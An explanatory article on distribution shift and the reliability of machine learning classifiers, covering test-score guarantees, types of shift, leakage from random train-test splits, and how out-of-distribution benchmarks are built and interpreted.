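# Distribution shift between training and test data, and what it does to the reliability of machine learning classifiers

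## What does a test score promise, and what is distribution shift?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels emails "spam" or "not spam", and another classifier might label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In machine learning, developers gather examples for which they already have the right label, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match those labels as often as possible, so nobody has to write out the rule for choosing a label. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained a classifier and the data on which they later test or use it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes such shifts as normal in practice, with examples such as medical images from another hospital's machines, lane markings in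 another city and speech in another accent.

Agreement with the training labels is weak evidence that a classifier is good. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case of a program that stores every training example and looks up the answers. It scores 100% on those examples but can only guess at new ones. Developers therefore keep back some labelled examples, the test set, and score the finished classifier on those. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test examples the classifier labels correctly. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split of the data the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on beating the best existing score on a shared test set.

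### What a held-out score guarantees

A test score is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. The developer checks the classifier on a few thousand inputs to estimate its accuracy over all the inputs it might receive, much as a pollster questions a sample of voters to estimate the views of the whole electorate. Statisticians describe the source of the examples by a probability distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability that input x and label y occur together. The standard assumption is that all examples, for both training and testing, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that drawing one example does not change the chances of drawing any other. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same P(x, y). The classifier's true accuracy is then the probability that it correctly labels a new example drawn from P(x, y).

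How far can the test score stray from the true accuracy? An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives an answer for any classifier and any distribution. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 25 Generalization*, uses its two-sided form, which for n test examples and a margin ε reads

$$P\big(|\text{test accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}|>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test examples and a 5% chance that the true accuracy falls outside the margin ε, $2e^{-20000\varepsilon^2}=0.05$, so $\varepsilon^2=\ln(40)/20000\approx 0.000184$ and ε is about 0.0136. If a classifier scores 92% on those examples, its true accuracy is between about 90.6% and 93.4%, with 95% confidence. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The bound is also a little conservative. Dive into Deep Learning uses the one-sided form, which needs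 roughly 15,000 examples for a margin of one percentage point, while the usual normal approximation needs 10,000.

The argument holds however the classifier works, provided the developer chose it before looking at the test set. Chan shows that someone who tries M classifiers and keeps the best must multiply the right-hand side by M. For 100 classifiers, that widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.0. Even this corrected bound does not apply when developers adjust a model after seeing its test score, although Dive into Deep Learning adds that the worst-case theory may overstate how much harm this does in practice.

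The argument also requires that the test examples come from the same distribution as the data the classifier will be used on, and more test data cannot make up for a failure here. A million examples would cut the margin to 0.14 points but would still give the developer no bound on accuracy under any other distribution. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a deliberately absurd example in which everyone starts calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". The pictures stay the same, so nothing in them could reveal the change, but a classifier with 92% accuracy now has 8%. Any guarantee about shifted data therefore requires an assumption about how the data may shift. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also insist on this in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and add that no single model is likely to cope with every reasonable shift.

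The textbook also describes a less absurd case, from a startup that some of its writers once advised. The company was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or other differences unrelated to the disease. A randomly chosen test set from the same collection would have confirmed the near-perfect score. Hoeffding's bound would have held, but for a population of sick older men and healthy students, which is not the population a clinic would test.

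### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The economist James Heckman proposed a correction for biased sample selection in 1974, before machine learning researchers took up the problem of unrepresentative samples. The term "covariate shift" goes back to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira; "covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, defines dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, as a difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

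The main kinds follow from two ways of writing the joint distribution as a product:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Here P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label. Each kind of shift is defined by which of these factors change between training and test data and which stay the same.

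In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The inputs look quite different, but a drawn cat is still a cat. This shift harms models that have learned P(y|x) correctly for only some inputs. In the opening chapter of the 2009 book, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit but not the risk that goes with it, so a model that has P(y|x) right everywhere does not need to be corrected. By contrast, a straight line fitted to a curve will be close to the curve where the training points were dense, but it may be far off where the test points are. The cartoons are a harder case because photographs provide little or no evidence about inputs like them. The textbook remedy is to weight each training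 example by the ratio of its probability in the new data to its probability in the old, but this ratio is infinite for inputs that could never have occurred in training.

In label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. The standard example is medical diagnosis, where a disease becomes rarer or more common while its symptoms stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the label.

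Label shift can do its damage without touching accuracy. Take a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of sick people) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of healthy people), and give it to 1,000 people of whom half are sick. It flags 450 of the 500 sick and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 healthy. Accuracy is 90%, and so is precision, the share of flagged people who really are sick. Now let prevalence fall to 10%. Of 100 sick people the test flags 90; of 900 healthy people it wrongly flags 90 as well. It is right about 90 sick and 810 healthy people, so accuracy is still 90%, but precision has dropped to 90 out of 180, or 50%. A doctor who acts on a positive result is now wrong half the time. And 90% accuracy has itself become a poor score, since at this prevalence a doctor could match it by telling everybody they are healthy. (Accuracy stays exactly level here only because sensitivity and specificity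 are equal. With a specificity of 80% it would have fallen from 85% to 81%.)

In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different label. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a classifier trained to label photographs of drinks with one region's names will be wrong in another, even if the photographs are the same. Concept shift also happens over time, as job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness change. When the change is large, there is little alternative to collecting new labels and retraining, according to Dive into Deep Learning.

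These kinds of shift are less separate than their names suggest. In the medical example, the probability of illness given a positive result fell from 90% to 50%, which is a change in P(y|x), although neither the disease nor the test had changed. It is label shift because P(x|y) stayed the same, which lets the clinic correct for it without any new diagnoses. Suppose the clinic sees only that the test now flags 18% of people. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the new prevalence p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18, which gives p = 10%, and the clinic can use this to correct its reading of a positive result. If the test had also become less sensitive, the same calculation would give the wrong prevalence, and the clinic could not tell from the 18% figure alone.

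Real cases don't always fit the categories people put them in. Dive into Deep Learning presents the blood-test startup as an example of covariate shift. But nearly every older man in the startup's data was sick, while many older men who come to a clinic are not, so the probability of disease given an older man's blood had changed too. Storkey's term "sample selection bias" fits better because whether a person entered the data depended on the label.

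### New domains, changed mixes and adversaries

One can also sort shifts by where the new data come from. *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, lists changes over time, between environments and between groups, and treats these as mostly separate from the three definitions above.

In some shifts, the inputs come from a new domain, which is a source that was absent from training, such as a different hospital, a different country, or paintings instead of photographs. Storkey uses "domain shift" more narrowly for a change in how people measure things, as when a company writes recognition software for its own cameras and then sells it for use with other cameras. Later writers mostly use the term for any new source.

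In a subpopulation shift, by contrast, every kind of input was present in training and only the proportions change. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on one group of people and 60% of the time on another. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the test set, its accuracy is 91.5%. If the proportions are reversed, its accuracy falls to 63.5%, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged. The first average was high because few people in the test set belonged to the group the classifier often gets wrong. For this reason, as Yu and colleagues report, researchers who build datasets for subpopulation shift concentrate on accuracy in the group where it is lowest, while those who study new domains mainly look at the average.

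Adversaries are a different problem because the new inputs depend on the classifier. Spammers see which messages get through and write more like them. Amir Globerson and colleagues, in another chapter of the 2009 book, model this as a game in which one player chooses the features a classifier relies on and the other deletes those whose loss would hurt it most. A test set collected beforehand is poor evidence about such an opponent, however varied it is. The opponent need not be malicious. Dive into Deep Learning imagines a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, everyone applies in Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy, so shoes no longer predict repayment.

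### What "out-of-distribution" means

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. Both terms are relative to the training data, so cartoons are OOD for a classifier trained on photographs but ID for one trained on cartoons. Saying that a classifier was tested on OOD data therefore conveys very little without naming the training distribution and how the test data differ from it. A single OOD input may look ordinary. Any patient in the clinic with 10% prevalence could have gone to the one with 50%, and only the mix of patients differs between the two. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that where the two distributions overlap, no method can in general identify individual OOD inputs perfectly.

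Writers disagree on how much the term covers. Yu and colleagues apply it to any difference between the training and test distributions, as do Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs often use it more narrowly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of that work, says that for most tasks an OOD input is one whose true label is not on the classifier's list, such as a picture of a dinosaur shown to a classifier with no dinosaur category. The two usages call for opposite behaviour, because a good classifier should still label a cartoon cat "cat" but should decline to label the dinosaur. Related terms are also used inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" for the arrival of new categories, while the textbook uses it for a change in what the existing labels mean.

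Even within one usage, the boundary can be a matter of judgment. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) considers gradually distorted images and finds no principled point at which they stop being in-distribution. It suggests calling a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This gives a clear boundary, but it makes "classifiers do badly on OOD data" true by definition, and what counts as OOD changes with every new classifier. If OOD is defined in terms of the data instead, the loss of accuracy remains something to measure.

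In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) worry that researchers will mistake progress on one type of out-of-distribution (OOD) data for progress on all types. They distinguish four types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and ask researchers to state the scope of the shift they studied. It would be enough, for example, to say that a classifier was trained on X-rays from one hospital and tested on X-rays from another, with the same list of diagnoses.

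## Why do random train-test splits flatter a classifier?

The usual test of a classifier is much easier than testing it on X-rays from another hospital. The developer collects one dataset, shuffles it and sets aside, say, a fifth of the examples as the test set. Because the split is random, Hoeffding's inequality gives the score a margin of error. But anything peculiar to the dataset then appears in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can rely on it without lowering its test score.

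### What the two parts have in common

When a hospital randomly splits its chest X-rays into training and test sets, both sets contain images from the same few machines and the same weeks. The same handful of radiologists labeled both sets, so each one's habits in borderline cases appear in both. The sets also share the hospital's way of collecting images. If staff use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, the look of a portable image will predict illness just as well in the test set as in training. Some images may be in the files twice, perhaps at different sizes, and many patients will have had several X-rays, so the same image or patient can appear in both sets.

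A random split leaves the same machines, years and habits in both the training and test sets, so it cannot show what happens when they change. Duplicates and repeat patients cause a different problem. They break the assumption that test examples are independent of training examples, because a classifier may be tested on an X-ray of a patient after training on another X-ray of the same patient.

Suppose a dataset has 50 images from each of 100 patients. Half the patients are sick, and all of a patient's images carry the same label. The developer shuffles the 5,000 images and trains on 4,000 of them. Any given test image almost certainly comes from a patient who also has images in the training set. Each of that patient's other 49 images has about a 20% chance of being in the test set, so the chance that all of them are is below $0.2^{49}$, or less than 1 in $10^{34}$. A classifier could therefore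 score about 100% on the random split without learning anything about the disease, by recognising each patient, perhaps from the shape of their ribs, and repeating that patient's training label. It would score 50% on new patients, because it could only guess their labels.

More images of these patients would not expose the problem. With 1,000 test images, Hoeffding's margin is 4.3 points, and that margin is valid for the classifier's accuracy on further images of the same 100 people. If the developer instead sets aside all the images of 20 patients, the test is fairer but much noisier. The test set still has 1,000 images, but the classifier's answers on one person's images will tend to be right or wrong together, so the set is worth closer to 20 independent observations than 1,000. With 20, the margin is 30 points.

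Real classifiers usually rely partly on recognising patients and partly on detecting signs of the disease. If a classifier recognises the patient in a share r of the test images and is right on a share a of the others, its score is r + (1 − r)a. With r = 0.6 and a = 0.7, the score is 88%, although the developer should expect 70% on new patients. A classifier that recognises no patients but diagnoses 88% of the images correctly gets the same score.

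Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect on public data about Parkinson's disease. One dataset has 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with the disease. AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick case above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.892 when the researchers split the data by recording and 0.780 when they kept all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split. Guessing gives 0.5. (Their main voice comparison also changed the weight given to each class in training, so the split may not explain the whole fall.) Another dataset has 5,875 recordings that 42 patients made at home, about 140 each, and the task is to predict how severe their symptoms are. When the researchers changed only the grouping, R², the share of the variation in severity that the model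 explained, fell from 0.105 to −0.037. A negative value means that the model did worse than predicting the average for everybody. Using a random forest, a more flexible type of model, did not recover the loss on either dataset. Both groups of people are small, so the exact figures are rough.

Splitting by image may also have inflated some near-perfect results on leukaemia. Entrants in the original competition on C-NMC 2019, a public set of cell images, got modest scores, whereas later researchers who split the data by image reported almost perfect ones. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that the difference is partly due to patients whose images appear in both the training and test sets, since a model can learn how one patient's sample took the stain.

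But duplicates do not always raise the score. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 28.8% of the official test images in the most widely used public collection of brain tumour scans had a near-identical copy in the training set. They trained nine kinds of neural network, and removing all 460 of these images from the test set changed balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, by less than one point on average. This is good evidence that the duplicates themselves were not producing the high scores, but weak evidence that the scores are sound, because the test set still contained other scans of patients in the training set. Of the test images that the researchers could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from a patient who also had images in the training set. The collection also merges several sources with different mixes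 of diagnoses, and a program given only file properties such as size and dimensions could tell tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959.

### The dispute over random splits in language research

Some researchers have recommended random splits to fix a different problem. For years, developers used one fixed division of *Wall Street Journal* articles, known as the standard split, to compare part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. With a shared test set, a new tagger can win because it happens to suit those particular articles. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) retrained six taggers, reproduced the published ranking on the standard split, and then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits. The Stanford tagger had beaten one called LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, but it was significantly better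 on only one of the random splits. On a re-annotated version of the articles, it was significantly better on none of the random splits, and it was worse on 14 of them.

Gorman and Bedrick also found that accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits. They attributed this to the standard split keeping articles whole, while a random split scatters an article's sentences across the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the test set, and such imbalances are much rarer in a random split. Sentences from the same article thus cause the same problem as records from a repeat patient. This mattered little for their comparison of taggers, because the ranking stays the same if a random split raises every tagger's accuracy by about the same amount.

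In *Is the Best Better?*, Szymański and Gorman (2020) ran 20 rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part in turn. They then used a Bayesian model to estimate how likely one tagger was to beat another on new data. They estimated a probability of a little over 80% that LAPOS and the Stanford tagger were equivalent for practical purposes. But they added that the datasets must be a representative sample of a coherent population of datasets.

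Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, replied that this condition is far from being met. They took seven tasks and found a new sample of text for each, from similar sources, that any user would expect the system to handle. For example, a tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* had to tag articles from the news agency Xinhua, and an emoji predictor trained on several weeks of tweets had to predict emojis for tweets from a later day. They then tested which way of splitting the original data gave the result closest to that on the new sample. Besides standard and random splits, they tried a split by length, which put the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set, and an "adversarial" split, meant to maximise the Wasserstein distance between the two parts (roughly, the effort needed to turn one collection of data into the other). Finding the most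 different split is computationally infeasible, so they picked a random point and used its nearest neighbours as the test set.

| Task | Standard split | Random split | Split by length | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Which listed word a sentence contains | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Whether two words have changed places | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
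| Headline writing | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (higher is worse) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | none | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | none | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The rows use different measures. For five tasks, the figure is the share of a random guesser's errors that the system avoids, $(p_s-p_b)/(1-p_b)$, where $p_s$ is the system's score and $p_b$ is the guesser's. A value of 0 means the system does no better than guessing, and a negative value means it does worse. Headline writing uses the same formula, but the baseline is a program that copies the article's first sentence, and the score counts two-word sequences shared with the real headline. For translation quality, a program predicts how much correction a translation needs, and the figure is the typical size of its error. Lower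 is better in that row, so 0.767 is the worst result.

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks. The largest gap was on the test for swapped words, in which a simple classifier had to decide, from the output of the language model BERT, whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had changed places. It made about 80% fewer errors than guessing would on the random split, but only 45% fewer on the new sample. If guessing is right half the time, accuracy fell from about 90% to 72.5%. The deliberately hard splits also overestimated performance on some tasks, five of the seven for the split by length and four for the adversarial split.

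The choice of split also reversed a ranking, which is a bigger problem for Gorman and Bedrick's argument. Søgaard and colleagues removed their tagger's last layer, which chooses a sentence's tags jointly instead of one by one. This lowered the tagger's score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits, but raised it slightly, though significantly, from 0.927 to 0.930 on the Xinhua articles. So random splits cannot always be trusted even for comparisons, although this is one small reversal on one task.

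The researchers summarized their table by averaging the squared difference between each split's result and the result on the new sample. The average was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for splits by length and 0.011 for adversarial splits. These averages mix measures that don't belong together, and the swapped-word test accounts for more than half of each. Without that test, the averages recalculated from the table are about 0.015, 0.008 and 0.004, so at least the order does not depend on it.

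How strongly this counts against random splits depends on how much the new samples differ from the original data. Søgaard and colleagues call them "in-domain", meaning that they come from similar sources, and offer some evidence that they are not unusually different. A simple classifier could tell the tagger's development data from its standard test set 64% of the time, and from the Xinhua articles only a little more often, 69% of the time. But articles from another news agency or tweets from a later day still come from a different distribution. The random split was a poor guide to performance on this slightly different text, which a user would regard as the same, but it did not misjudge performance on more text from the original distribution.

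Researchers have not agreed on a rule for splitting data. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) notes that a 2023 study of speech recognition favoured random splits over adversarial ones, and attributes the disagreement largely to how few languages, datasets and types of model each side has tested.

### Annotators who write both parts

A language dataset often has a few hundred authors or fewer, because researchers pay crowdworkers to write the sentences and the busiest workers write many of them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied the effects of this in three datasets. MNLI is for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither), and OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. They first gave BERT the identity of each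 example's writer along with the text. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA, 1.7 on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on MNLI, though the rise on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. Then they trained BERT to identify the busiest writers from the text alone. It did well on CommonsenseQA and for the top writer of OpenBookQA, who had written 24% of the examples, but poorly on MNLI.

The main experiment tested the model on examples by people who had written none of its training data. For each dataset, the researchers took five groups of five occasional writers and compared accuracy on each group's examples with accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA, the difference ranged from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 higher, and on MNLI from 4.6 lower to 2.5 higher. Each group's figure is noisy (the smallest OpenBookQA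 group had written only about 44 questions), but large drops in all five OpenBookQA groups are unlikely to be due to chance.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar writers had simply written harder questions. They took the five busiest writers one at a time, held out all of a writer's examples, and then moved between 10% and 30% of them into the training set while keeping its size the same. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the rest rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. So few examples would not raise accuracy that much if the questions were merely hard, so the model must have been learning how the person writes. On MNLI the change was marginal. MNLI has about 400,000 examples, some 36 times as many as CommonsenseQA, and its busiest writers account for smaller shares of the data. The problem therefore seems to be worst in small datasets with few writers. Geva and colleagues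 recommend using different writers for the training and test sets. This doesn't remove habits that most writers share, which researchers call annotation artifacts.

### Leakage across the sciences

Shared patients and shared writers are both cases of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed their data. They sort it into eight types under three headings. In the simplest cases, the training and test data are not properly separate, because there is no test set, duplicates appear in both, or the researchers used the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose inputs. In others, the model has an input it should not have, such as a prescription for blood pressure drugs when the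 task is to predict high blood pressure. In the third group, the test set does not represent the population the scientific claim is about, because it contains the same people as the training set, data from before the training period, or a biased sample.

Using the test set's diagnoses to choose a classifier's inputs can greatly inflate its test score. One dataset on the genetics of Parkinson's disease has blood samples from 59 people, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity for each. With so many measurements and so few people, some measurements will match the diagnoses by luck, including those in the test set. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis picked the most predictive measurements from all 59 people before splitting the data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.711 when they used only the training data to pick them. Picking measurements by how much they varied, without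 looking at the diagnoses, did not inflate the score.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that reported leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. One review of satellite imaging examined 17 papers and found that all of them used training and test sets that were not independent. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so its totals don't show how common leakage is in science as a whole. The totals also include problems other than bad random splits, since some of the papers had no test set. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

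Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had complete code and data. Four of the papers claimed that complex machine learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and they found leakage in those four and no others. Once they had corrected the errors, the complex models were no better in three of the four, and in the other their lead in AUC (the same measure as AUROC) shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The leakage had helped both kinds of model, but the complex ones more. This is stronger evidence than the reversed taggers that a test that inflates scores may not inflate them equally for all models.

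### Splits by group, by time and by place

In a split by group, the developer assigns whole patients, annotators or articles to either the training set or the test set. The right group depends on where the classifier will be used. Splitting by patient is enough if it will be used on new patients at the same hospital. If other hospitals will use it, the developer has to hold out whole hospitals, because a split by patient leaves the same machines and staff in both sets.

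In a split by time, the developer trains on data from before a certain date and tests on later data. Søgaard and colleagues showed what a random split can miss by training three versions of their headline-writing model on similar amounts of news and testing all of them on headlines from 2004. The version trained on news from 1999 to 2003 scored 0.208, and the version trained on news from 1994 to 1998 scored 0.161. Copying an article's first sentence scored 0.110, so the version trained on older news had only about half the newer one's advantage over copying, partly because "US" had been replacing "U.S." in headlines. A version trained on a random half of all ten years scored 0.205, almost as much as the most recent one. A random split of the whole archive would also have put headlines from 2004 in the training data, which would have hidden the drop in score from training on older news.

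In a split by place, the developer holds out whole regions. Ecologists and soil scientists use such splits for models that fill in a map from scattered measurements. Nearby places tend to have similar soil and vegetation, so with a random split, a model can do well on a test point by copying the training point next to it. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a case in which random cross-validation gave estimates up to 40 percent more optimistic than spatial cross-validation, which tests on one held-out region after another.

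### When the random split is right

All of these alternatives assume that the classifier will be used on data from new people, later dates or other regions, which may be false. A speech recogniser on a phone may only ever be used by the phone's owner. Testing it on strangers would then underestimate its accuracy, and a random split of the owner's recordings would give a better estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this by defining dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about a population with the same dependence.

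The best-developed version of this objection comes from mapmaking. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) point out that a map covers a definite area, so its accuracy is an average over the places in that area. One can estimate this average by checking the map at a probability sample of places, in which every place has a known, nonzero chance of selection. They say the estimate is valid without any adjustment for similarity between neighbouring places. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) adds that this holds for any model and any source of training data, as long as the sample is independent of the training process. If many places on the map are easy to predict because they lie close to a training point, that raises the map's actual accuracy.

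Testing a model is difficult when the only available data are those used to train it. If surveyors have measured the soil every 10 kilometres across a country, no place is more than about 7 kilometres from a measurement. Holding out blocks 200 kilometres across would put a point in the middle of a block about 100 kilometres from the nearest training data, which makes the test far harder than any prediction needed for the map. Random cross-validation is much closer to the real task, and may even be a little strict, since a held-out point is at least 10 kilometres from its nearest neighbour. But if the surveyors measured only along the roads of one province, a random split tests the model very close to its training data, while most of the map is far from any measurement.

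The 2023 review of geospatial modelling reports that Wadoux and colleagues found errors in both directions. Standard cross-validation overestimated accuracy when the data were clustered, and some spatial methods severely underestimated it. Supporters of spatial cross-validation have accepted part of the criticism. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) recommends such methods for evaluating models but says its results probably do not apply to the accuracy of maps. Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report a consensus that an independent probability sample of the area is best, but no agreement on what to do when no such sample is available, which is common.

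Most developers of classifiers are in that position, and often a worse one. A mapmaker with enough money can visit places at random because they all already exist, but nobody can draw a random sample of next year's patients or of the hospitals that have yet to buy the software.

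## How are out-of-distribution test sets built, and what does a drop on one mean?

To estimate how a classifier will perform next year or in another hospital, researchers have to build a test set that stands in for data they cannot yet sample. Their methods differ in how much of the original setting they keep.

| How researchers build the test set | What they keep | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original collection | Source, instructions, list of labels | Dates, annotators, chance details of the procedure |
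| Take a new source or later period | Task and list of labels | Often many things at once |
| Reweight subpopulations | The groups and the examples within each | The share of each group |
| Corrupt the inputs | The original examples and their labels | Added noise, blur or spelling errors |
| Write challenge cases | The rules of the task | A pattern the classifier may rely on, and often the style too |

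A test set built by repeating the original collection process should differ least from the original data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, and existing models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Data from a new source tests deployment more realistically, but a drop is harder to interpret. If accuracy falls at another hospital, the cause may be the machines, the patients, the staff who chose the labels, or all of them.

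Artificial corruption makes the cause of a drop clear, because a researcher can add blur to the original test images, score the same classifier on both versions, and attribute any drop to the blur. But the result may not carry over to other shifts. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note that models can withstand corrupted images and still do badly on images from another dataset. They also cite a training method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

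Researchers write challenge cases to test for a suspected weakness in a classifier. If they suspect that it relies on word overlap between two sentences, they can write pairs in which word overlap suggests the wrong answer. A low score supports the suspicion, but it may have another cause. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) points out that such test sets usually differ from the training data in other ways too. For example, sentences produced from templates have unusual syntax, and questions that require arithmetic have different content from the training questions.

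Researchers can also simulate all of the data, which lets them decide which inputs will remain reliable. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model predicts a number Y from two inputs, A and B. A has variance E², and Y is A plus noise with the same variance. B is Y plus noise with variance 1. The best line for predicting Y from A has a slope of 1 for any E. For B, the slope is 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 when E = 1 and 0.89 when E = 2, so a model that learned to use B at one value of E will be wrong at the other. The simulation shows that this failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

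Published benchmarks can't be used to estimate how much accuracy classifiers lose under a typical shift. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which ordinary models lost a lot of accuracy. They list others on which a real shift did little harm, including Yelp reviews by new users. Their benchmark is therefore useful for studying large losses, but an average over it would overstate the typical loss.

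### Which in-distribution score to compare with

A drop is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score, so its size depends on both. Researchers commonly take one model and compare its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution with its accuracy on the new data. Koh and colleagues call the in-distribution measurement "train-to-train" because the model is both trained and tested on the training distribution. However, the two scores come from different test examples, and the new ones may be harder for any model.

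In one of the WILDS datasets, the model has to find individual heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America. Farmers plant wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart. Suppose a model trained in Europe scores 80% on European fields and 60% on North American ones. If a model trained on just as many North American photographs scores only 68% in North America, then 12 of the 20 points lost are due to harder photographs and only 8 to training in the wrong place. The drop can also understate the effect of the shift. If the European model scored 80% in both places but a local model scored 90% in North America, there would be no drop, even though the shift lowered the European model's score there by 10 points.

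Training and testing on the new distribution, or "test-to-test", removes this problem because both models are tested on the same examples. But it needs as much labelled training data from the new distribution as from the old one, which Koh and colleagues did not have for any of their ten datasets. They usually used "mixed-to-test" instead, in which they replaced some of the training examples with examples from the new distribution, kept the training set about the same size, and tested on the new distribution. A model trained this way has to fit both distributions, so it may score lower than one trained only on the new data, which would make the loss from the shift look too small. If it does well on both, then the new examples are not too hard for that kind of model.

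Train-to-train is a reasonable choice when the two sets of domains should be about equally difficult. For example, WILDS has wildlife photographs from 323 cameras, and dividing the cameras randomly between training and test is unlikely to put nearly all the difficult ones on one side. The same reasoning doesn't apply to photographs from just two continents, because one continent could be much harder than the other.

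For subpopulation shift, researchers often compare average accuracy with accuracy on the worst group. These two figures are computed on different test examples. Accuracy on a group may be low because the training set contained few examples of it or because its examples are hard to classify, and the comparison can't show which. Accuracy on a small group also varies by chance. Suppose a classifier has a 70% chance of being right on each product review, whoever wrote it, and the test set has 100 reviews from each reviewer. The standard deviation of accuracy across reviewers is about 4.6 points, so accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile will be about 64%, six points below the average by chance alone.

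The remaining option is to pool the old and new data and split them at random, keeping the training set at its original size. This is easy, but the test set then mixes both distributions, so it may be harder or easier than the new data. Random splitting also brings back any overlap in patients, writers or machines that the original split had removed.

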